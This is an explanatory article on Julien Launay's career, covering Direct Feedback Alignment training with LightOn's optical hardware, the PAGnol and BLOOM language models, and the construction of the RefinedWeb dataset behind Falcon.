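# Julien Launay's career: LightOn, BigScience, Falcon, Adaptive ML and Datadog

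## Doctoral research at LightOn: training neural networks without backpropagation

Julien Launay is a French machine-learning researcher and company founder best known for his work on open language models, whose parameters anyone can download. He started in 2019 at LightOn, a Paris company that computes with light, where he looked for ways to train neural networks without backpropagation. In 2021 and 2022 he helped design BLOOM, the research collaboration BigScience's open model. From 2022 he led work on the Falcon models for the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. In 2023 he ran the extreme-scale team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, before co-founding Adaptive ML, which builds software for tuning models to a business's needs. The monitoring-software company Datadog bought Adaptive ML on 30 June 2026.

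Launay holds bachelor's and master's degrees in engineering and physics from ENS Paris-Saclay and a master's in fluid mechanics and numerical modelling from École Polytechnique, according to the Cryptologic Foundation's biography *Julien Launay*. He combined his job at LightOn with doctoral research at the physics laboratory of the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. On his personal website, he dates his work on alternatives to backpropagation to "my Ph.D.", and the physicist Florent Krzakala lists him among the former members of a research group. Krzakala connected the laboratory and the company. He worked at the laboratory until he moved to EPFL in Lausanne in September 2020, and he had co-founded LightOn with the optics researcher Sylvain Gigan and others, according to LightOn's *Livrer une GenAI inégalée aux entreprises*.

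### What backpropagation does, and what DFA replaces

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. The last layer produces a prediction. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce an error score called the loss. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and the loss measures how poor its predictions are. By 2020, researchers had found that this loss falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as models, datasets and computing budgets grow. This gave laboratories a reason to build ever larger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, which made the cost of training a pressing problem.

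To change a weight in the right direction, a training program has to know how much that weight contributed to the error. Backpropagation works this out with the chain rule of calculus, starting from the output and moving back one layer at a time. Direct Feedback Alignment (DFA), which Arild Nøkland introduced in 2016, skips the layer-by-layer part. Write Wᵢ for the weights of layer i, hᵢ₋₁ for the numbers coming in from the layer before, aᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ for their weighted sums, f for the non-linear function and δaᵢ for the slope of the loss with respect to aᵢ. Leaving out the step size, the two rules that Launay, Poli and colleagues (2020), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures*, set side by side are:

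```
Backpropagation:  δWᵢ = −[ (Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ δaᵢ₊₁) ⊙ f′(aᵢ) ] hᵢ₋₁ᵀ
DFA:              δWᵢ = −[ (Bᵢ e)        ⊙ f′(aᵢ) ] hᵢ₋₁ᵀ
```

The sign ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and e is the error at the output, which for the common losses is the prediction minus the right answer. The two formulas differ only in the first bracket. Backpropagation needs δaᵢ₊₁, so the computer must finish layer i+1 before starting on layer i. DFA replaces the bracket with the final error multiplied by Bᵢ, a random matrix that is drawn once and never changed. Once the prediction is in, the computer can therefore update every layer at the same time. DFA also removes Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ, the transposed copy of the next layer's weights. Neuroscientists had long objected to that term, because the brain has no known way of sending a signal backwards through the same connections.

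A network can learn from a random matrix because its updates do not have to point exactly where backpropagation's would. A small enough step lowers the loss if it is within 90 degrees of that direction. Because B is fixed, the ordinary weights can drift during training towards values that make the random signal useful, a process called alignment. In *Align, then memorise* (2021), Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues later developed a theory of this process for shallow networks, in which the network goes through an alignment phase before it fits its data.

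Launay's first paper on the subject, *Principled Training of Neural Networks with Direct Feedback Alignment* (Launay, Poli and Krzakala, 2019), used the angle between the two updates as a diagnostic. Launay, Poli and Krzakala noticed that the theory doesn't require a separate random matrix for each layer. They used slices of one large matrix instead, which saved most of the 55 gigabytes of memory that separate matrices would have needed for the image-recognition network VGG-16. That let them try DFA on VGG-16 with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but it reached only 0.7% accuracy, against 75.2% for backpropagation. The problem was in the convolutional layers, which scan an image with a small set of shared weights. Those weights stayed essentially random. They hypothesised that a layer needs spare freedom to solve its task and align with B at the same time, and that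 convolutional layers have too little.

### A random matrix made of scattered light

DFA suited LightOn because its central operation is multiplying a vector by a large, fixed, random matrix. Light does this naturally when it passes through a cloudy material. Backpropagation could not use a device based on this effect, because it multiplies by the network's current weights, which change at every training step.

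In LightOn's Optical Processing Unit (OPU), a panel of tiny mirrors writes the vector onto a laser beam as on and off pixels. The beam then passes through a medium that scatters it many times, so each point on the far side receives a random mixture of all the inputs, and a camera records the resulting pattern. The medium acts as the matrix, so nobody has to store or even know the matrix's entries. The camera measures brightness, which gives |Be|² instead of Be, so the LightOn team recovered Be by making the light interfere with a reference beam. Because the mirrors can only be on or off, the software rounds each entry of the error to −1, 0 or 1.

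*LightOn Optical Processing Unit* (Brossollet, Cappelli and colleagues, 2021), which Launay co-authored, describes the machine as a commercial product. It took up to 1 million inputs and gave up to 2 million outputs, corresponding to a matrix of 2 trillion entries. The paper reports a speed of 1,500 trillion operations a second on 30 watts, though all of those operations are multiplications by a matrix that users cannot choose.

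In the first training run with the device, described in *Light-in-the-loop* (2020), Launay, Poli and colleagues taught a network with two hidden layers to read handwritten digits. The device did the random multiplication, and a GPU, the graphics chip used for most training, did everything else. The network got 95.8% of test digits right. The same algorithm run entirely on the GPU reached 97.6%, and leaving the error unrounded added only 0.1 points, so most of the small loss wasn't due to rounding. A follow-up in December 2020, *Hardware Beyond Backpropagation*, extended the optical method to networks that process graphs. In it, Launay and his co-authors argued that traffic between machines would become the bottleneck for very large models, and that DFA needs far less of it.

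### The 2020 study: eleven architectures

Digits are an easy test, and the ImageNet failure had suggested that DFA might be good for little else. The NeurIPS 2020 study was Launay's answer. With Iacopo Poli, François Boniface and Krzakala, he argued that image recognition should not be the only yardstick and ran DFA through four domains, eight tasks and eleven architectures. A selection of the results gives the range:

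| Task (network) | Measure | Backpropagation | DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting ad clicks (DeepFM) | AUC, higher is better | 0.7954 | 0.7956 |
| Predicting ad clicks (Deep & Cross) | AUC, higher is better | 0.8104 | 0.8009 |
| Classifying papers by citations, Cora (GraphConv) | Accuracy | 80.1% | 79.9% |
| Classifying papers by citations, PubMed (DNAConv) | Accuracy | 87.2% | 79.9% |
| Rendering synthetic 3D scenes (NeRF) | Signal-to-noise ratio, higher is better | 31.01 dB | 25.41 dB |
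| Predicting Wikipedia text (Transformer) | Perplexity, lower is better | 29.8 | 52.0 |

DFA did well on the recommender systems and graph networks. On two of the three recommenders, its AUC (the chance that the model ranks a clicked item above an unclicked one) was within 0.001 of backpropagation's. It fell significantly short on the third, Deep & Cross, since a difference of 0.001 already counts as significant on this dataset. Most of the graph networks were only two layers deep, and on the deepest, DNAConv, the gap with backpropagation on PubMed was over seven points.

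NeRF learns a 3D scene from pictures and then draws it from new angles. Trained with DFA, it produced images that were consistent across viewpoints and better than those of two older methods that used backpropagation. They were blurrier than the images from NeRF trained with backpropagation, with a gap of 5.6 decibels, or roughly 3.6 times the squared error.

The Transformer result mattered most for what came later, since the Transformer is the architecture behind modern language models. A perplexity of 52 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as an even choice among 52 tokens. DFA scored 95.0 with settings borrowed from backpropagation, and changes to the optimiser lowered this to 52.0. That version still used backpropagation within each block of layers, with the random signal delivered once per block. When the researchers delivered the signal to every sub-layer instead,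 the best perplexity was 93.3. A network with only its top layer trained scored above 400, so DFA was clearly improving the deeper layers. Launay and colleagues thought intensive tuning could close the remaining gap with backpropagation.

In the paper's "Broader Impact" section, they also warned of a drawback that the study's benchmarks did not measure: researchers knew much less about training with DFA, and about the behaviour of the resulting networks, than they did about backpropagation. Decades of work on adversarial attacks, interpretability and fairness had assumed backpropagation. They asked others to re-check that work for alternative methods before anyone scaled DFA up.

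### The 2022 test

Two years later, when LightOn had turned to language models, Launay put the optimistic reading to a harder test with Matthew Filipovich, Alessandro Cappelli and Daniel Hesslow. Comparing methods at one model size cannot show whether a method that performs worse but needs less compute is the better choice, because the saved compute might train a larger model that makes up the difference. In *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues, 2022), they therefore fitted a scaling law to each method to test the hypothesis that DFA would give a lower loss for the same computing budget.

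They trained GPT-like models of 57 million to 509 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of English web text. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of data, the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight updates each take about 2ND arithmetic operations, so backpropagation takes about 6ND. DFA replaces the backward pass with one multiplication by a random matrix, which takes little compute, so it needs about 4ND, a third less. For the largest model, DFA needs roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ operations and backpropagation 9 × 10¹⁹.

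The loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of −0.071 for backpropagation and −0.040 for DFA. Ten times more compute therefore cuts the loss by about 15% with backpropagation and about 9% with DFA. Getting the same 15% cut with DFA would take about 60 times more compute. DFA was already behind at the sizes the team tested, and saving a third of the compute on every run cannot make up for its slower improvement, because that saving is a fixed factor while the gap between the methods grows with scale.

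The comparison was also set up in DFA's favour. The researchers tuned its settings separately, modified the method in four ways to help it, and did not count the compute for the backpropagation still used inside each block. They also tried a compute budget of 2ND, which assumes that a co-processor such as the OPU does the backward pass and the updates, with that work left uncounted. DFA still never outperformed backpropagation. They cite the 2020 study for the earlier belief that their results contradict, so Launay was publicly correcting his own optimism.

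Filipovich and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested one alternative method on one family of models. They also had not searched exhaustively over learning-rate schedules, though they thought the gap was too large for that to matter. They pointed to uses where compute is not the issue, such as making networks harder to fool or protecting the privacy of training data.

### A billion parameters, trained optically

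The optical work continued nonetheless. *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures with direct feedback alignment* (Wang, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports training networks of more than a billion parameters with an OPU, a claimed record for any unconventional hardware. Launay is one of the fifteen authors. The journal PNAS published the work in 2026, as co-author Carron announced on the blog Nuit Blanche.

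According to the preprint, the language model had 1.07 billion parameters, of which 330 million received the optical signal directly. It learned from about 1.2 million tokens of film dialogue and could look back over only 24 tokens at a time. It had close to 900 parameters per training token, whereas the largest model in the 2022 study had about 60 training tokens per parameter. Optical training took about 20 hours, compared with about 2 for backpropagation in the same configuration. The model's output was laid out like a film script, but there was little logical connection between the lines. The preprint presents the run as proof that the method works at this size and does not claim that it is fast.

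Climate projection suited the device better because the vectors are much longer. A Transformer with 134 million parameters, which mapped emissions and similar inputs to surface temperatures, did about as well with optical DFA as with backpropagation. On the same task, a fully connected network with 1.3 billion parameters did much better with optical DFA, partly because the training settings favoured it, according to the paper.

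The researchers base their case for the future of optical training on its speed. On synthetic data, in a network with 96 layers of 3,080 neurons each, it took 13.09 milliseconds per example, compared with 13.39 for backpropagation. It remained faster at sizes up to 2.7 billion parameters, and they expect it to reduce training time by around 24% at very large scale.

These findings are consistent with the 2022 result, because the timing runs measured how fast a network gets through its examples, while the scaling laws measured how much it learns from a given amount of compute. Wang and colleagues accept that DFA generally does worse for a given amount of GPU compute, but reply that optics moves work off the GPU. The 2022 test had already allowed for this by cutting the compute counted for DFA by a third, and by two thirds in the generous version, both more than the projected 24%. The negative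 finding therefore still holds for GPT-like language models. DFA is more promising for very wide networks on problems like the climate task, where it loses little or no quality, but nobody has yet shown a large saving there in a full training run.

### DFA in 2026

Other groups are still trying to fix the method. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, report that a small vision Transformer reached 0.72% accuracy on ImageNet with plain DFA, compared with 73.58% with backpropagation. Their variant reached 66.27%, but it replaces the fixed random matrix, the one thing an OPU supplies, with a small network that learns during training. Caillon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees*, also close much of the gap and keep the parallel updates for most training steps.

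Later work raises doubts about some of the older evidence for DFA. In *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss*, Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026) trained a network on small photographs with DFA and got 29.7% accuracy. They got 34.9% when they left the inner blocks at their random starting values and trained only the rest, so DFA had made those blocks worse than untrained ones. The usual evidence, accuracy plus the alignment angle that Launay, Poli and Krzakala had recommended in 2019, did not reveal this. Launay's own Transformer experiments are less open to this doubt, because in both 2020 and 2022 he and his co-authors compared DFA with networks in which only the top layer had learned, and DFA performed clearly better each time.

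## Language models at LightOn and in BigScience

LightOn came to language models through its hardware. In *Photonic computing for large-scale AI applications*, co-founder Laurent Daudet (2025) traces this to May 2020, when OpenAI presented GPT-3. By his figures, a single training run of that model took 3 million GPU-hours and cost $5–10 million. LightOn put one of its OPUs in a supercomputer to find out whether it could speed up such training. In the process, its staff learned to train language models on ordinary GPUs and noticed "an immediate market" for them. In 2021 LightOn split the two lines of work, making language models its product and moving the optical hardware to internal research.

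In *Challenges in Bringing Large Language Models to the Market*, a talk at the French supercomputing forum Teratec, Launay (2022) gave his title as "Extreme-Scale Project Lead". LightOn used "extreme scale" to mean models with billions of parameters. He drew on two projects, BigScience and LightOn's Muse, a commercial text service in French, Arabic, Spanish, German and English. He also created the Akronomicon, a public leaderboard of the world's largest machine-learning models. Carron announced it on his blog, Nuit Blanche, and added that LightOn was on the board "for the moment".

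### PAGnol

LightOn built its first language model, PAGnol, with the ALMAnaCH team at the French computing institute Inria. The name stands for *pré-apprentissage génératif* (generative pretraining) and is also the surname of the novelist Marcel Pagnol. When LightOn announced the model in May, it promised that its photonic hardware would speed up the larger models to follow (LightOn, 2021). They trained PAGnol itself without optics, on GPUs in Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer.

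*PAGnol* (Launay, Tommasone and colleagues, 2021) describes four GPT-like models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The largest, PAGnol-XL, was then the largest French language model. Training it took about 3 petaflop-days, about the same as CamemBERT, a French model with only 110 million parameters. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day.

Launay and his co-authors saved compute by stopping training early. OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws implied that, for a fixed amount of compute, a large model stopped well before convergence performs better than a small one trained to convergence. The team had about 30 billion tokens of filtered French web text, and under these laws one pass through it was about right for a model of 1.5 billion parameters. They trained PAGnol-XL with 1.3 times the predicted optimal compute, which was a fifth of what full convergence would have needed.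 They trained the smallest model on the same text, using nine times its optimal compute. The 6ND rule from the DFA study gives the same total for PAGnol-XL, since 6 × 1.5 billion × 30 billion is 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations, or 3.1 petaflop-days.

Perplexity on French Wikipedia fell from 43.4 for the smallest model to 28.9 for the largest, and PAGnol set a new best score on a French summarisation test. The team also fitted a scaling law for French. Its exponent was −0.036, compared with OpenAI's −0.050 for English, so ten times as much compute would cut the loss by about 8% in French and 11% in English. They suggested that French word forms and longer sentences might explain the difference, but this is a guess, since the two fits used different data, code and hardware. The French fit also left out the two largest models because interrupted training had distorted their curves.

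The team first trained PAGnol on OSCAR, a collection of web text sorted by language with little further filtering. CamemBERT had also been trained on OSCAR, but a model of that kind only fills in missing words, so bad training text is easy to overlook. PAGnol generated open-ended text, and the prompt "Bonjour je suis" ("Hello, I am") often produced pornographic text. Launay and his colleagues then switched to CCNet, which uses another language model to keep only web pages that resemble Wikipedia articles.

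LightOn's optics and language model businesses have remained separate. The optics went "back to the lab", as Daudet put it, while the language models led to Paradigm, a platform for companies and public bodies. LightOn, which sells Paradigm, is listed on the Paris stock exchange (LightOn, 2026).

### BigScience and Launay's part in it

PAGnol was about a hundredth the size of GPT-3. Neither a French start-up nor most universities could close that gap alone, and BigScience was an attempt to close it collectively. It began when GENCI, the French agency for scientific computing, granted time on Jean Zay to a group built around Hugging Face and French language researchers. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) count more than 1,200 registered participants from 38 countries, hundreds of whom contributed directly to the project's releases. They note that EleutherAI was the only non-corporate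 group outside China developing large language models before BigScience.

BigScience produced BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that works in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Its training corpus, ROOTS, contained 1.61 terabytes of text from 498 sources. Volunteers chose most of these sources by hand, and fluent speakers set the filters for each language. The volunteers had not gathered enough text, so 38% of the corpus came from a later version of OSCAR.

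BigScience divided the work among 30 working groups. It lists Launay and Iz Beltagy, of the Allen Institute for AI, as chairs of "Architecture and Scaling", the group that designed the model. The group had to choose the type of Transformer and then work out the best model size and quantity of data for the available compute. Chairs coordinated the work and organised the decisions. The group's two main papers credit Launay with "equal supervision", shared with Colin Raffel on the first and with Beltagy on the second, and other people are the first authors of both. The BLOOM paper lists him among 35 major contributors.

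### Which architecture, and which training task

The group's first study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2022, addressed a disagreement over how to design and pretrain language models. GPT-3 was a *causal decoder*, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Google's T5 was an *encoder-decoder*, in which one half of the network reads the whole input in both directions and the other half generates the answer. A third design, the *non-causal decoder*, is a single network that reads the input in both directions and then generates text from left to right. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, GPT-3 had learned by predicting the next token, whereas T5 had learned by filling in masked stretches of text.

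In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) trained models with six combinations of architecture and pretraining task, each on 168 billion tokens of C4, a filtered web corpus. The decoders had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders 11 billion, but the compute was nearly equal because each token passes through only about half of an encoder-decoder. They then measured zero-shot performance, meaning how well a model does a task from instructions alone, on 30 datasets in two benchmark collections.

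Immediately after pretraining, the causal decoder scored highest on EleutherAI's collection, averaging 44.2%, compared with 43.5% for the non-causal decoder, 39.9% for the encoder-decoder and 32.9% for random guessing. On the other collection, all three scored within a point of chance, so those results did not show which was best.

The ranking changed after multitask finetuning, which trained the models on a further 13 billion tokens of many tasks written as instructions. An encoder-decoder pretrained to fill in masked text came first on both collections. The non-causal decoder with the same pretraining was a close second on EleutherAI's collection and well behind on the other.

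Two features of the design affect how far these results can be generalized. Next-token prediction draws a training signal from every token, while the masked task draws one from about 18% of them. The researchers matched the amount of text each model read, because compute depends on that amount, so they were comparing performance for a given compute budget. EleutherAI's prompts also imitate those that OpenAI had tuned for GPT-3, a causal decoder, so their wording could have favored causal decoders. The researchers checked this and traced the decoders' advantage on that collection to particular tasks, above all LAMBADA, which tests next-word prediction, rather than to the wording.

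A project with one large training run could not train both of the winning models, so Wang, Roberts and colleagues looked for a way to convert one into the other. They took a finished causal decoder, let it read its input in both directions and continued its training on masked text. It reached the same loss 3.3 times faster than a non-causal decoder trained from scratch. They recommended starting with a causal decoder and converting a copy before any multitask finetuning. BigScience followed the first part of this advice and made BLOOM a causal decoder.

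### A design for one million GPU-hours

The second study was used to choose the rest of the design. BigScience had 384 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs for 18 weeks, or about 1.16 million GPU-hours. The group converted this into 4,500 petaflop-days, 23% more than GPT-3's training had used. This was enough for only one full training run, so in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested the options on models of 1.3 billion parameters, most of them trained on 112 billion tokens. They scored the models by average zero-shot accuracy on 27 tasks, where guessing gives 33.3%.

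The clearest result concerned position encoding, which gives a Transformer information about word order. ALiBi, which weakens the attention between tokens as the distance between them grows, scored highest at 43.70%. Learned embeddings, which add a trained vector for each position, scored 41.71%. Rotary embeddings, which PAGnol-XL had used, rotate a token's internal vectors by an angle that depends on its position, and they scored 41.46%. A model with no position encoding scored 41.23%, since a causal decoder can infer some of the order from the fact that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

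The activation function SwiGLU did slightly better than the standard GELU (42.95% against 42.79%), but it seemed to run slower, so the group chose GELU for BLOOM. Further tests showed that the slowdown came mainly from a layer width that divided badly across the GPU's processors, and the group recommended SwiGLU for future models.

Multilingual training lowered performance in English. A model trained on 13 languages scored 38.55% on the English tasks, against 41.72% for one trained only on English from the same source. On a language-inference test in eight languages, it averaged 44.47%, level with a somewhat larger multilingual model from Meta that was trained on over four times as much text. In models below a billion parameters, the loss for three of the rarer languages, Malayalam, Odia and Telugu, rose again towards the end of training, while the largest model in that series, at about 6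 billion, kept improving in every language. CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever* nonetheless stated that mixing languages "often yields better results than monolingual models". The group's own study had shown the opposite for English and did not include this comparison for any other language. LightOn later won 1.85 million core-hours on the MeluXina supercomputer for research on multilingual models, according to EuroHPC JU's *Pathways to Efficient Extreme-scale Multilingual Models*.

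To choose the final size, the group fitted its own scaling law, which put the optimum at 392 billion parameters and 165 billion tokens. They treated the parameter count as an upper limit because 165 billion tokens would have included almost no text in the rarer languages. They decided on 300–400 billion tokens instead, which limited the model to 160–200 billion parameters under the 6ND rule for training compute. From 20 candidate shapes, they picked one with 70 layers and 176 billion parameters, partly because it ran 3% faster than a deeper candidate.

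DeepMind's revised scaling laws, published while the study was under way, suggested that BLOOM was far too large for its compute budget. The same compute would have been better spent training a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues acknowledged this but said they could hardly have followed the advice, because ROOTS did not contain enough text. There is also some doubt about whether conclusions drawn from models with 1.3 billion parameters apply to BLOOM, which is 135 times the size of most of the test models. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues mention later evidence that Transformers start to behave differently above 6.7 billion parameters.

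### Curated text against web text

The same study compared training corpora, a question that became central to Launay's next project. The Pile, assembled by EleutherAI, combines web pages with curated sources such as academic papers and computer code. C4 and OSCAR both come entirely from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and C4 is the more heavily filtered. The group trained the same model on each and compared the results with OpenAI's:

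| Model | Parameters | Training text | Tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience | 1.3 billion | The Pile | 112 billion | 42.79% |
| BigScience | 1.3 billion | C4 | 112 billion | 42.77% |
| BigScience | 1.3 billion | OSCAR | 112 billion | 41.72% |
| BigScience | 1.3 billion | The Pile | 300 billion | 43.46% |
| BigScience | 13 billion | OSCAR | 300 billion | 47.09% |
| OpenAI Babbage | 1.3 billion (assumed) | Undisclosed | 300 billion (assumed) | 45.30% |
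| OpenAI Curie | 6.7 billion (assumed) | Undisclosed | 300 billion (assumed) | 49.28% |

Le Scao, Wang and colleagues concluded that mixing curated sources with web text improves zero-shot performance over Common Crawl alone. Their results support only the narrower claim that a well-filtered web corpus matched a curated one, while a poorly filtered one did not. The Pile beat OSCAR by about one point, but it beat C4, which is pure web text, by only 0.02. That gap is too small to count as a difference when only one model was trained on each corpus.

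Launay emphasized data more in his Teratec talk. One slide reads "Model quality is all about data quality", and he suggested, with a question mark, that training data matters more than most modelling choices. He relied on the comparisons with OpenAI's models, in which Babbage beat BigScience's model of the same presumed size and Curie beat one about twice its own size. Those gaps are suggestive, but nobody outside OpenAI knew what data its models were trained on, and their sizes were inferred. In the controlled tests, switching to ALiBi gained two points, more than any change of corpus did.

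His other argument was about quantity. Launay calculated from the revised scaling laws that a model with 100 billion parameters needs at least 2 trillion tokens. He estimated that a year of Common Crawl contains about 2 trillion high-quality tokens in English, 260 billion in French and 8 billion in Hindi. At the same ratio, the French text would be enough to train a model with 13 billion parameters, and the Hindi text one with 400 million. The Pile, at 800 gigabytes, also falls well short of 2 trillion tokens. He called dataset construction "more akin to magic" than method, and warned that "data moats", large private collections, could hinder research. If curated sources could not supply enough text, the remaining option was to filter the web better, which he and his colleagues tried next with RefinedWeb.

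## Falcon and the RefinedWeb dataset

Launay could filter the web on this scale because of LightOn's partnership with the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi. In December 2021, TII announced that the two would use LightOn's experience with language models to build Noor, a platform for training very large models (TII, 2021). Its first product was a 10-billion-parameter Arabic model, also called Noor. TII's *Technology Innovation Institute Announces Launch of NOOR* (2022) describes it as the largest Arabic language model to date and lists its hardware as 128 A100 GPUs. The training text mixed web pages with books, poetry, news and technical writing, and a machine-learning filter selected text that resembled good reference sources. For RefinedWeb, the partners dropped both the curated sources and the learned filter.

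### Launay's role

The Cryptologic Foundation's biography places Launay at LightOn from 2019 to 2023 and at TII in 2022 and 2023, leading the development of Falcon-180B. The dates overlap, probably because he did TII's work as a LightOn employee. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) lists his affiliations as LightOn and the physics laboratory of the École Normale Supérieure. Five of the nine authors, including first author Guilherme Penedo, belonged to LightOn and four to TII, which paid for the dataset. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023), published a few months later, lists all fourteen authors under TII, but it does so in a single line for the whole team, which is weaker evidence of who employed whom.

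Launay appears first under leadership in the Falcon paper's list of contributions, alongside TII's Ebtesam Almazrouei and Mérouane Debbah. He also appears under pretraining, the experiments on data and architecture, evaluation and writing. He does not appear under web data, where Penedo comes first, so the RefinedWeb pipeline was mainly other people's work. Baptiste Pannier and Daniel Hesslow, who later founded Adaptive ML with him, wrote the code for distributed training.

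### From Common Crawl to RefinedWeb

DeepMind's revised scaling laws imply that a model the size of GPT-3 needs about 3.5 trillion training tokens, so the team aimed for 3 to 6 trillion tokens of English and ruled out any source that needed hand curation. Except for language identification, they also avoided machine-learning filters, which can remove too much text by or about minorities.

They began with every Common Crawl release from 2008 to early 2023. They filtered by web address first because this takes little compute. The filter dropped pages from a blocklist of 4.6 million mostly pornographic domains, along with pages whose addresses contained suspicious words. One word like "porn" was enough to exclude a page, but it took two milder words, which spared medical and legal sites. The team also blocked Wikipedia, arXiv, Reddit, GitHub and other standard curated sources, so that nobody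 could attribute RefinedWeb's results to them.

Next, a program called trafilatura extracted the main text from each page's raw HTML, leaving out menus and advertisements. A small classifier then identified each page's language and rejected pages where no language reached 65% confidence.

The quality filters used simple rules to remove pages with too many repeated lines or phrases, and pages with abnormal lengths or too many symbols, which are often machine-generated spam. A line-by-line filter removed leftover text such as "3 likes" or "sign-in". If those lines made up more than 5% of a page's words, the filter removed the whole page.

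The last step was deduplication, both approximate and exact. Common Crawl was too big to deduplicate in one go, so the team split it into 100 parts and deduplicated each separately. They kept a running list of the URLs they had kept so that a page from one part would not be kept again from another.

| Stage | Share of the stage's input removed | Share of Common Crawl left |
|---|---|---|
| Address filter, text extraction, language identification | 52% | 48% |
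| Repetition, quality and line filters | about half | 23% |
| Approximate and exact deduplication | about half | just over 10% |

Language identification accounts for most of the first cut, since over 40% of the pages were not in English. The last two rows are approximate because the team switched from counting documents to counting tokens partway through. The result was about 5 trillion tokens from 10 billion pages. TII released 600 billion tokens, or 12%, and kept the rest private, along with the pipeline's software.

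### How approximate deduplication works

Many web pages are copies of a template with a name or a phone number changed. Comparing whole pages for exact matches misses these copies, but MinHash, a technique from the 1990s, detects them. For example, the short pages "please call our help line on Monday" and "please call our help line on Friday" each contain six pairs of adjacent words. They share five of the seven different pairs, so their similarity is 5/7, or 0.71.

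A hash function gives every pair a number that looks random, and the program keeps only the lowest number for each page. Both pages end up with the same minimum if the lowest of all seven numbers belongs to a shared pair, but not if it belongs to "on Monday" or "on Friday". The chance of a match is therefore 5/7, the same as the similarity. With many hash functions, the share of minimums that match is a good estimate of the similarity, so the program does not need to compare the texts.

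The RefinedWeb team used runs of five tokens instead of pairs of words, and 9,000 hash functions. Comparing every page with every other was out of the question, so they divided each page's 9,000 numbers into 450 groups of 20. Two pages counted as duplicates if all 20 numbers agreed in at least one group. For a similarity s, the probability of that is:

```
P = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰
```

This gives 99.4% for a similarity of 0.8, 76% for 0.75, about 42% for the two help-line pages and less than 0.1% for 0.5. The program then kept one random page from each cluster of duplicates. The largest clusters contained hundreds of thousands of pages, including cookie notices and "domain for sale" pages.

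The exact step removed every copy of any run of more than 50 tokens that occurred more than once. In a small test, models averaged 43.5% on three tasks without deduplication, 46.6% with MinHash alone, 47.2% with the exact step alone and 47.1% with both. Adding MinHash to the exact step therefore did not improve quality, but the team kept it because it scales more easily and shrank the data by nearly 40% before the exact step, which has to hold the whole dataset in memory.

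### Can web text alone beat curated text?

To compare datasets, Penedo and colleagues trained identical models on each in two sizes, 1 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens and 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens. They measured average zero-shot accuracy on six English tasks, such as choosing the right ending for a passage or answering school science questions. They also applied their own filters and deduplication to The Pile and C4, but trained only the smaller models on the results.

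| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 56.2% | 59.8% |
| RefinedWeb before deduplication | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| RefinedWeb before filtering and deduplication | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| C4 | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| OSCAR (2021) | 55.0% | 59.1% |
| OSCAR (2022, not deduplicated) | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| The Pile | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| C4, cleaned by the RefinedWeb team | 56.4% | – |
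| The Pile, cleaned by the RefinedWeb team | 55.2% | – |

RefinedWeb beat The Pile by 2.8 and 1.9 points. Almazrouei and colleagues consider a gap of 1.38 points very likely to be real, so these gaps probably are too. They concede that the gap between RefinedWeb and C4 is too small to be conclusive. C4 was limited by its size, about 360 billion tokens.

The result held in longer runs. After 350 billion tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 50.1% on a set of commonly reported tasks when trained on RefinedWeb and 47.1% when trained on The Pile. BigScience's model of the same size, also trained on The Pile, scored 46.1%, so the team's training set-up explains little of the RefinedWeb model's lead. OpenAI's Babbage scored 47.8%. Launay had said in his Teratec talk that he suspected better data explained Babbage's lead over BigScience's model. RefinedWeb's score makes that more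 plausible, since the team overtook Babbage by changing only the corpus.

The paper's subtitle goes further, claiming that web data alone outperforms curated corpora. The best reason to doubt this is that cleaning The Pile raised its score by 1.8 points, closing nearly two-thirds of its gap with RefinedWeb. The remaining one-point gap is below the team's own threshold. Much of RefinedWeb's advantage therefore came from better cleaning, which can also be applied to curated text. The tests also covered only English-language tasks, and the team expected web text to do badly on code. The experiment does establish that, for small models on such English-language tasks, well-cleaned web text is at least as good as the best-known public curated corpus. That was still an important result because curated text is in short supply.

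### What Falcon itself learned from

The Falcon models were trained on curated sources as well as web data. The mixture was 76% English RefinedWeb, 8% web text in other European languages, 6% books, 5% conversations from sites such as Reddit, 3% code and 2% technical writing. The team added the curated sources to make the models useful for more purposes, and did not expect them to raise benchmark scores. In a test of models with 1 billion parameters, one trained on the full mixture scored 53.5% and one trained on RefinedWeb alone scored 53.2%.

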